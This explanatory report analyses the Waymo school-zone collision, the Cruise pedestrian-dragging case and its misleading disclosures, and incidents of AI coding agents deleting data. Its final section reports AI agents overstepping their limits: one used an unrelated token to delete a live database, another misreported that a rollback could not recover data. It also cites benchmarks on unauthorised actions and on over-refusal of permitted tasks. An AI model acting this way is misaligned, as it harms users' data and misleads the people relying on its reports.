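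Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the right rear door of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo's lane. She moved towards the front of that vehicle and crossed "at a rapid pace" through the gap between it and the vehicle ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban (a large SUV). The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had come from the car's left, so she was nearly past it when it hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

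The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but it had been 15 mph about 40 feet (12 metres) further back. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, which describes a visit to the site before the NTSB's release, assumed the 15 mph limit applied and concluded that the car was speeding. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, knew where the limit changed but thought the car had probably been speeding moments earlier.

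The car may have exceeded 15 mph inside the 15 mph zone, but the published figures do not show that it did. With firm braking, it would have started to brake about 4 metres before the impact, about 8 metres past the end of the zone. A car can go from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating gently, at 0.8 m/s². The NTSB has not published the car's speed at the boundary.

The car's speed of 17 mph in a 25 mph zone does not show that the software was being careful, because the car had turned the corner only about four vehicle lengths earlier and may still have been speeding up.

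### A double-parked SUV or a queue of traffic

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its own investigation on 28 January. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV differently. It states that the child ran "from behind a double parked SUV", and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

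Waymo's blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* mentions a "tall SUV" and a "stopped vehicle" but not double parking. The company's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes vehicles "stopped in the opposing lane of travel", which fits the NTSB's description of a queue. The NTSB is probably right about the SUV, because its investigators had video from a school security camera and from the car, whereas NHTSA wrote its summary within five days of the collision. Both agencies could be right about the street as a whole if some vehicles were double-parked and others were queuing.

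Whether the vehicles were double-parked or queuing at a stop sign affects what a careful driver would have foreseen. A vehicle double-parked near a school at 8.30 in the morning is probably letting a child out, so it is a warning much like the parked bus in *Toropdar*. People queuing at a stop sign normally stay in their cars, so on most streets a driver passing them would have little reason to expect a child between two of the cars.

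The distinction matters less outside a school at drop-off time, because a child in the fifth car of a queue may well get out and walk the rest of the way. Waymo had some reason to know this, since its car had just let somebody out at a stop sign by the school.

The distinction could matter more to software than to a human driver. A developer might use a rule that allows for hidden people near parked vehicles, as the occlusion-aware planner in the *OnCue* tests does. That rule would not apply if the software classed the Suburban as waiting traffic, although the Suburban hid the girl just as well as a parked vehicle would have. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even a fairly small occluded area can hide a child, and a gap in a queue is large enough.

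It is also unclear what the car's sensors recorded before the girl came into view. Waymo says its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge. If a camera had already recorded a door opening on the fifth vehicle, the car had a specific sign that someone might be about to cross. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release its video to show what the child had been doing.

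### Waymo's comparison with a human driver

According to Waymo, the car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. Using a model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system.

The difference is a real benefit if the model is right. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, and the experts in *Gadsby* expected little injury at such a low speed.

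Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thought Waymo had made the wrong comparison. He explains in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model measures how a driver responds once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should have been more careful before that. A careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risks of a school drop-off. He told Axios that such a driver might also have taken another route.

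Koopman also objected to the word "suddenly" in Waymo's account, because a pedestrian could hardly appear from behind an SUV any other way. He made the same complaint about Zoox, another robotaxi company, whose car had hit an opening car door six days earlier. A careful driver who saw someone sitting in a parked car might have slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

Two of Koopman's criticisms go too far, though his main point does not depend on either. He contrasts the careful human with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", but this car was driving 8 mph below the limit. He also writes that Waymo came very close to a fatal crash, but even if the car had not braked at all, it would have hit the girl at 17 mph. The research cited in *Gadsby* puts the average risk of severe injury at 10 per cent for an impact at 16 mph, and the risk of death is lower.

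Riggs, who directs a programme on autonomous vehicles and cities at the University of San Francisco, viewed Waymo more favourably. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, he noted that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more.

### How much slower the car needed to be going

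Waymo's figures are enough for a rough estimate of the speed at which the car would have stopped in time. When a car brakes at a steady rate a over a distance s, the square of its speed falls by 2as, whatever speed it started from. Here the speed fell from 17 mph to 6 mph, so:

2as = 17² − 6² = 253

A car that started at speed v₀ and braked equally hard over the same distance would therefore have hit the girl at:

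impact speed = √(v₀² − 253)

The impact speed is zero when v₀ is about 15.9 mph, so at or below that speed the car would have stopped before it reached her. Waymo says the car hit her at under 6 mph, so the threshold is a little higher. If the impact was at 4 mph, for example, the threshold was 16.5 mph. It must be between 15.9 and 17 mph.

The table applies the formula to other starting speeds. The last column gives the full stopping distance for a car that reacts in a fifth of a second and brakes at 6.5 m/s².

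| Starting speed | Impact speed in this collision | Full stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19 mph | 11.8 m |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 7.9 m |
| 17 mph (actual) | 6 mph | 6.0 m |
| 16 mph | under 2 mph | 5.4 m |
| 15 mph | no contact | 4.8 m |
| 10 mph | no contact | 2.4 m |

If the car had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet, it would have stopped less than half a metre short of her.

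The estimate depends on several simplifications:

- Rounding: if "17 mph" was really 16.5, the threshold falls to 15.4 mph.
- Reaction distance: a slower car covers less ground before its brakes act, so it has slightly more room to brake. This raises the threshold to between about 16.1 and 16.3 mph.
- Braking: real brakes take a moment to reach full force. A slower car takes longer to cover the same distance, so its brakes would do more of the work before it reached her. But software that judged the situation less urgent might also brake less hard.
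- Timing: a slower car would have arrived later. The girl was nearly past the car when it hit her, so a few tenths of a second might have let her get clear even if the car had not stopped.

The extra time is a legitimate reason to slow down, and citing it is not the coincidence-of-location fallacy. But it is the hardest of these effects to calculate, because she might have seen a slower car and hesitated in front of it.

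The same arithmetic can test Koopman's argument. A human driver doing 17 mph would have hit the girl at 14 mph if they had braked as firmly as the Waymo but started about a third of a second later. To stop in time with that delay, the driver would have had to approach at between 12.5 and 14 mph. A driver approaching at about 14 mph would have hit her at roughly 6 mph, as the Waymo did.

So a human who slowed by about 3 mph because of the school would have done as well as the Waymo, and one who slowed by 5 mph would have avoided her. Researchers could measure whether careful drivers pass a queue outside a school that slowly. The school's camera may have recorded how fast other drivers passed that morning.

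This reasoning uses information nobody had beforehand. Waymo could not have known that the girl would step out at a distance where a 1 mph difference in speed would determine whether the car hit her. If she had stepped out when the car was a metre closer, it would have hit her even at 15 mph.

The stopping distances in the table are a better guide to how the choice looked at the time. A child who steps out closer than the stopping distance is at risk. Slowing from 17 to 15 mph shortens that distance by about a fifth, and slowing to 10 mph shortens it by about 60 per cent. Anyone could therefore have known before seeing the girl that going slower would reduce the risk, but slowing by 1 or 2 mph would have prevented only some of the possible collisions.

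### What the three approaches would require

A California court, probably with a jury, would decide any claim about this collision. The British cases are still useful for comparison because the judges in them also had to decide what a careful driver should do.

A British judge would very probably find a real risk here, because it was drop-off time, children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a tall vehicle blocked the view. It is less clear how much that risk required a driver to slow down. The judges in *Gadsby* and *MW v Wilkinson* accepted speeds of up to 20 mph, but one driver had a green light and the other was passing well after school had finished. The court in *Paramasivan* wanted about 15 mph.

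A speed of 17 mph is close to the borderline in these cases, and the 15 mph limit just down the road would help the girl's lawyers. The girl would probably win if the judge decided that 15 mph was the reasonable speed, because the car would have stopped at that speed, but she would lose if the judge accepted 17. The car needed to be going only 1 or 2 mph slower, a far smaller reduction than in *Kite v Nolan*.

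Waymo could reasonably argue that if a careful human may pass the queue at 14 mph, and its car at 17 mph is no more dangerous than that human, it is hard to call the car careless. But the legal test is whether a further precaution was reasonable, and this one would have cost almost nothing. Passing 40 metres of queue at 15 mph instead of 17 takes about 0.7 seconds longer. The car was empty, so no passenger would have lost any time. If one person had been waiting in a car behind, the delay would have cost about 0.4 cents at the US Department of Transportation's rate. Under the Hand formula, that is worth paying to cut the chance of a death by 1 in 3.3 billion.

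The second argument seems stronger, at least outside a school. But it could be repeated for each further reduction in speed, so a court has to decide where to stop applying it. The Hand formula alone would probably require a speed well below 15 mph at drop-off time.

The girl's conduct would not settle whether Waymo was careless. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said early on that she had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. In a British court, that would mainly affect her share of the blame.

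**A sight-distance rule.** If rule 126 of the British Highway Code requires only the northbound lane to be clear, nothing suggests that the Waymo was going too fast. It needed about 6 metres to stop, and the queue was in the other lane.

If the gaps between the queuing vehicles also count, 17 mph was too fast. The car's distance from the girl when she came into view is not public, but it can be estimated from Waymo's figures. She was about 5.4 metres ahead if the car reacted in a fifth of a second, or about 9 metres ahead if the human in Waymo's model takes a full second to react. A driver with a one-second reaction time can stop within 5.4 metres from about 9 mph, and within 9 metres from about 14 mph. Even if the car reacted in a fifth of a second, it could have stopped in time only from speeds up to just over 16 mph.

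The Braunschweig model allows a car to pass a hidden gap at 17 mph only if a person walking out of the gap would have to cover at least 2.5 metres to reach the car's path. For a child running at 10 km/h, the minimum is 4.4 metres. The NTSB has not published the clearance between the Waymo and the queue, but adjacent lanes on an ordinary street rarely leave that much room.

The cap would therefore have applied. Where the girl came into view, it would have been 9 to 14 mph, the same as under the stricter reading of rule 126. It would then have fallen to a crawl beside each gap.

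| Approach | Speed allowed where the girl appeared | Was 17 mph acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| British court test | No fixed figure, probably 15 to 20 mph | Arguable |
| Sight distance, lane ahead only | The 25 mph limit | Yes |
| Sight distance, including gaps in the queue | 9 to 14 mph | No |
| Braunschweig cap | 9 to 14 mph, then a crawl | No |

The cap and the stricter sight-distance rule would have prevented this collision, but they would also slow the car beside every other queue at a stop sign. The narrow sight-distance rule would have let the car go 8 mph faster than it did. Only the court test takes the school into account, but it does not specify a speed.

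If a developer applied the cap only near schools, the software would have needed to keep applying it here after the 15 mph zone ended, because the queue was still a danger beyond that point.

### What the federal investigators have concluded

Neither investigation appears to have reached a published conclusion by early December 2026. The NTSB's account is still marked as preliminary, and the agency has not yet made a finding of fault. It intends to determine the probable cause and issue safety recommendations.

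The NTSB's account gives the car's speed, the speed limits and the sequence of events, but does not assess how well the software drove. In local coverage, Newton wrote that the NTSB's report "concludes that a Waymo robotaxi did not behave recklessly" and that the system had responded within its programmed capabilities, but the NTSB's account contains neither conclusion.

NHTSA's investigation is closer to the dispute between Waymo and Koopman, because the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians. NHTSA also planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact.

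The agency's written questions to Waymo cover much of what a court would want to know. The agency asked how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. It also asked for video from the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. Those records should show whether the software had noticed the girl, or any other reason for caution, before she stepped out. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

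Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story from 9 November, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome. The story is about a separate NHTSA inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing school buses whose red lights were flashing, and most of the violations under review happened after the company said the update was complete.

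Koopman argues that Waymo's trouble over school bus violations should have made it especially careful around schools. That trouble does show that the company knew before January that its cars had problems near schoolchildren. But a school bus with flashing lights is in plain view, so the violations are poor evidence of how the software handles a child it cannot see.

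## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian it had lost sight of

The girl in Santa Monica was hidden at first but visible by the time the car hit her. An earlier accident happened in San Francisco at about 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman, lost track of her underneath the car and drove on.

Most of the detail comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the accident. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and judged the car more harshly than Exponent did.

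### How the car came to hit her

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both set off across the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

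| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands 6.55 metres ahead of the Cruise car | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
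| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph | Rising |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on | 0 |

The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other. About a second after the Nissan struck her, the software began to lose track of her.

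Koopman argues that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. That standard is too demanding, because Exponent calculated that the last moment to start braking was the moment she landed, so the software would have had to recognise her instantly.

A more realistic alternative was for the Cruise car to brake when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The car was then about 23 metres from the point where it later struck her. With a 1-second reaction time and firm braking, it would have stopped in about 13 metres. Those distances are hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact.

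Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It added a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds to a braking time of just over 1 second, and compared the total with the 2.9 seconds the car took to reach her. But the car hardly braked during those 2.9 seconds, and a braking car would have taken longer to reach her. A driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have stopped just in time, while one who took 3 seconds would not. Exponent may be right about many human drivers, but its reasoning does little to excuse a system that can react much faster.

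### Why it moved off again

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether the car should stop where it was or pull over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the decision depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software treated anything other than a vehicle or a similarly large object as a possible person, so its failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian did not cause the dragging.

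Just before impact, the pedestrian was so low and close to the car that its body largely hid her from the lidar sensors. Only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in their view. The software wrongly placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

A second error was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, and would probably have stayed where it was if the map had been correct.

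The car had recorded several other signs that she was underneath it:

- Its anti-lock brakes had activated when the front wheel ran over her.
- A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.
- One of the wheels spun 3.8 seconds after impact because her body was resisting the car's movement.

The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

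### A probable hazard and a cheap precaution

A driver passing a parked van usually has no evidence that anyone is behind it, but the Cruise car had just hit something that its software treated as a possible person. It had no data showing that the person had got clear, so there was clearly a "real risk", in the sense British judges use the term, that the person was still in the car's way.

If the car had applied the tracking method described earlier for junctions to the ground beneath itself, it would have kept that space marked as possibly occupied, because a badly injured person does not move far in two seconds.

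A careful driver in this position keeps the car stopped and finds out what happened. Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Cardozo's objections to getting out and looking do not apply, because a person trapped under a stationary car is still there when the driver looks.

A driverless car cannot send anyone out to look, but it can wait for help. Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. According to notes of a later interview, one of them recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and being able to "see and hear the bumps". Koopman thinks the car should at least have waited for their approval before moving.

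The Hand formula strongly favors waiting. If the stationary car had held up 100 others for five minutes each, the delay would have cost about $280 at the US Department of Transportation's rates for time and average occupancy. The department values an incapacitating injury at about $1.25 million, so waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of one by more than about 1 in 4,500. Using the $8 million that SFist (2024) says Cruise paid the woman, the threshold falls to about 1 in 29,000, although that settlement also covered a collision that waiting could not have prevented. Another vehicle might hit the stationary car, which adds to the burden of waiting, but that risk is small on a street with a 25 mph limit when the car's hazard lights are flashing. Nobody has measured how often a person is still under a car after an impact like this one, but it must be far more often than once in 4,500.

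### A safe manoeuvre that depended on an unchecked assumption

The car was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. California's rules describe this as a low-risk condition that an automated vehicle resorts to when, for example, its driving system fails. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, because the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

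Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but only if nobody is under the car or against it. Cruise's software moved the car without confirming this, relying instead on an estimate of where the impact had been. That estimate was least reliable when a person was low down and close to the car, which is also when moving is most dangerous. The car was working as Cruise had designed it, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident.

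Stopping in place is also safe only under certain conditions, since a car stopped on a railway line is in danger. A designer therefore has to write down the conditions that make each fallback manoeuvre safe and have the software check them. When the software cannot tell whether they hold, it should risk the less harmful mistake. If a car may have hit a pedestrian on a city street, it should stay still, because moving unnecessarily can cripple someone, while an unnecessary stop only wastes a few minutes. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured moving because of public criticism of its cars for blocking traffic.

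In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars to update the collision detection system. Cruise said that with the update, the car that dragged the pedestrian on 2 October would have stayed still, but it did not explain how the new software decides when to move.

The company estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles by the time of the accident. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5 and 40 per cent, so the accident was hardly a freak event. The day after the accident, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the accident an "edge case", and the cars kept running for more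 than three weeks.

### What Cruise showed and told officials

On the night of the accident, police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in return for a copy of a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. A 45-second version from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, became available at 2:14 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day.

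Cruise staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what each group of officials saw and heard.

| Officials | Video | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full version, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA | Cut out before the car moved again; Cruise sent the full file that afternoon | Nothing at the meeting or in its first two written reports |
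| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled playing the full version, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full version, without problems | Confirmed that the car had moved with her underneath, when asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | None until 19 October | Nothing in the first phone call |

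The city officials noticed the car's second movement as soon as they saw a clear recording. Cruise showed journalists a clip without the dragging, and kept telling them that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" even after its staff knew otherwise.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the pull-over. The fines that followed were for poor reporting:

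- June 2024: the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) explains was the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information.
- September 2024: NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra oversight, as Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported.
- November 2024: Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

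Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, had found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In the 2024 agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The admission carries more weight than the earlier finding, because the firm was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators.

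Vogt resigned, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce. The company resumed driving with human supervisors in May 2024, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work that December.

### Who holds the recording

Judges in the British cases often had to estimate speeds from witnesses' memories and sketch plans. Cruise had a record of this accident accurate to hundredths of a second, but outsiders depended on the company to share it. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

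Exponent based its technical analysis on data that Cruise supplied, and warned that it could not guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. The public version omits large parts of the analysis to protect business information. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. State regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist. To its credit, Cruise published both reports, which let outsiders check some of Exponent's arithmetic.

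Investigators need a complete copy of any crash record, rather than only a clip the company chose. NHTSA told Cruise that it had discovered the dragging by watching the full video. Cruise had not mentioned the dragging in the meeting or in its first two written reports.

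## Software agents that act on systems they cannot fully see

Cruise's car moved off without establishing that the woman was clear of it. Software agents make similar mistakes with files and databases. A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or buy things. It has only the user's instructions and what its tools have returned so far, so everything else is hidden from it. But unlike a car beside a parked van, it can often look without getting closer to the danger.

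### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026 a software agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this sequence:

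1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a login credential that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete volumes.
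4. It sent one command to Railway, the company hosting the database, whose programming interface (API) did not ask for confirmation. The volume held the live data.

The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

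Railway later recovered everything, according to Abdelwahab in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also confirmed the recovery by email for Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption and the emergency work.

The agent could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to and read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation without reliable access to what caused its earlier output. A log of everything the agent read before it sent the command would be better evidence.

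Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, though he conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which to choose. Their accounts are consistent on the more important point, that the API deleted the volume immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway extended that delay to the API within days, so the precaution was evidently easy to add.

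### Two other deletions

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database belonging to the technology investor Jason Lemkin. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but LatestLY reproduces his later post saying that the rollback did work. The false statement was itself a hazard, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data or overwritten it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025) and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

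A developer described a larger deletion in September 2026, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives the fullest account. The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. In the last, the agent was clearing out a test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when it was meant to delete only about 7,300. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that 48,218 live files were lost in 103 seconds. The deletion also destroyed the stored history that the developer could have used to restore them.

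This hazard was visible because Windows labels junctions in an ordinary folder listing. The agent failed to recognise them, much as a car's software might misclassify a pedestrian its camera has recorded. A dry run, which lists what a command would do without doing it, could have exposed the mistake, because the list would have been more than seven times as long as expected. A dry run only helps if the agent or someone else compares the list with what the task should involve.

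### Which precautions carry over from vehicles

Some of an agent's precautions resemble a driver's, but the comparison breaks down in several places.

| Agent's precaution | Closest equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before writing | Edging forward to see round a van | The car has to approach the danger in order to see |
| Dry run | None | A car cannot rehearse passing the van |
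| Narrower permissions | A fence around a factory robot | Software permissions can be different for every task |
| Delayed deletion | Stopping distance | The host chooses the delay, while physics limits braking |
| Backup | None | A backup can restore data, but nothing restores an injured child |
| Asking a person | Cruise's remote assistance staff | An agent can usually wait without blocking a street |

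Speed matters much less for an agent. If the PocketOS agent had waited a minute before sending the command, it would have done the same damage unless it had used the minute to check. Once a command is sent, it cannot be stopped unless somebody builds in a delay, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. An hour would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A delay does not help if nobody notices the mistake, or if a payment or an email has already reached someone.

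The Hand formula therefore gives a clearer answer for agents than for cars. Suppose a look-up costs one cent and a wrongful deletion would do $20,000 of damage. The look-up is worth making if it prevents that loss at least once in two million times. Interrupting a programmer for a minute might cost $1, which raises the threshold to one in 20,000. That is still low enough to justify asking before a deletion, but not before every minor edit.

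Asking users for permission also becomes less useful with repetition. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who approves out of habit will also approve a dangerous one.

Looking can also cause problems. A web page may contain hidden instructions that mislead the agent, and what the agent reads may be out of date by the time it acts. The second problem was one of Cardozo's objections to making Pokora get out of his truck to look for trains.

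Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested artificial cases in which looking does harm. An agent reads records before travelling back in time to change something, but it cannot change any fact it has read. In one story, looking at a photograph first cuts the chance of success from 100 to 30 per cent. Across 30 such stories, DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56 per cent and GPT-4o-mini in 72 per cent. A general reminder attached to every record cut the rate to 6 per cent or less for three of the models, but other prompts did not help GPT-4o-mini. Real examples are rarer, but opening a message may send the sender a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up the sample.

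### Do agents check before they act?

*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair make the same request, but a background fact makes it permissible in one and forbidden in the other. For example, a user asks the agent to delete a retired database. The latest backup succeeded three days ago in one version, but in the other it failed and the last good backup is older than the rules allow.

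The researchers then removed some important facts from what the agent's ordinary tools returned. In some runs they also provided an audit tool that supplied the missing facts on request. The last column below shows how often an agent used that tool and then did the right thing in both versions.

| Model | Completed the permitted task, all facts available | Did the forbidden task, all facts available | Did the forbidden task at least once with facts missing | Looked up the facts and got both versions right |
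|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.0% | 3.0% | 21.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.3% | 4.0% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.0% | 77.3% | 97.3% | 3.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 85.3% | 75.7% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The fourth column makes the effect of missing facts look larger than it was, because each task had several tests and one failed test was enough to count the whole task as a failure. GPT-6 Luna failed at least once on 21 per cent of tasks, but in only 7.9 per cent of tests on average. Its low rate of forbidden actions came partly from refusing permitted ones. Qwen3-14B, by contrast, completed about 95 per cent of the permitted tasks when the audit tool was available, but it checked the facts and then finished properly in only 15 per cent. It would have scored highly on an evaluation that counted only completed tasks.

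Agents also seem to take little account of how much damage they could do. Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old code branches, and varied how clearly each instruction named the target and how serious a mistake would be. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would be contained, and in 64.0 per cent when it would affect shared or live systems. They responded a little more to vagueness, acting in 70.9 per cent of runs when the instruction named the target exactly and in 59.5 per cent when it was vaguest. When they acted on the vaguest instructions, they changed something they shouldn't have in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for the clearest.

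A careful person does the opposite, checking more when a mistake would do more harm. The results do not show how the best agents behave under human supervision, because Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models and switched off requests for confirmation.

Failing to ask is a common cause of unwanted changes in office work too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the models made a change the user had not authorised. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward an email when two had the same subject, even though the researchers had told the models to ask rather than guess. In half of the runs with unauthorised changes, the effects reached people outside the organisation, and restoring a backup cannot undo those effects.

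Too much caution is also a failure. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors with 263 pairs of tasks, in which an agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25 per cent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent. On average, the models acted correctly 80.6 per cent of the time and held back correctly 59.1 per cent of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting. All 17 models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

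Liu and colleagues found that several models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A careful person would check the instructions before cancelling. Better information would not have prevented many of the failures. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged only partway through, 74 per cent of the agents' failures to stop came after a tool had already returned that reason.

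### What developers tell their agents

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, asks the company's models to take special care before potentially destructive actions. Anthropic reasons that this is usually when stopping to ask a person is most worth the delay. On long tasks, the models should look for ways to avoid such delays, such as making choices that people can easily reverse. When something such as a refused permission blocks a task, they should be wary of concluding that a safeguard does not apply.

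In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects", so the agent has to judge which details are safe to guess.

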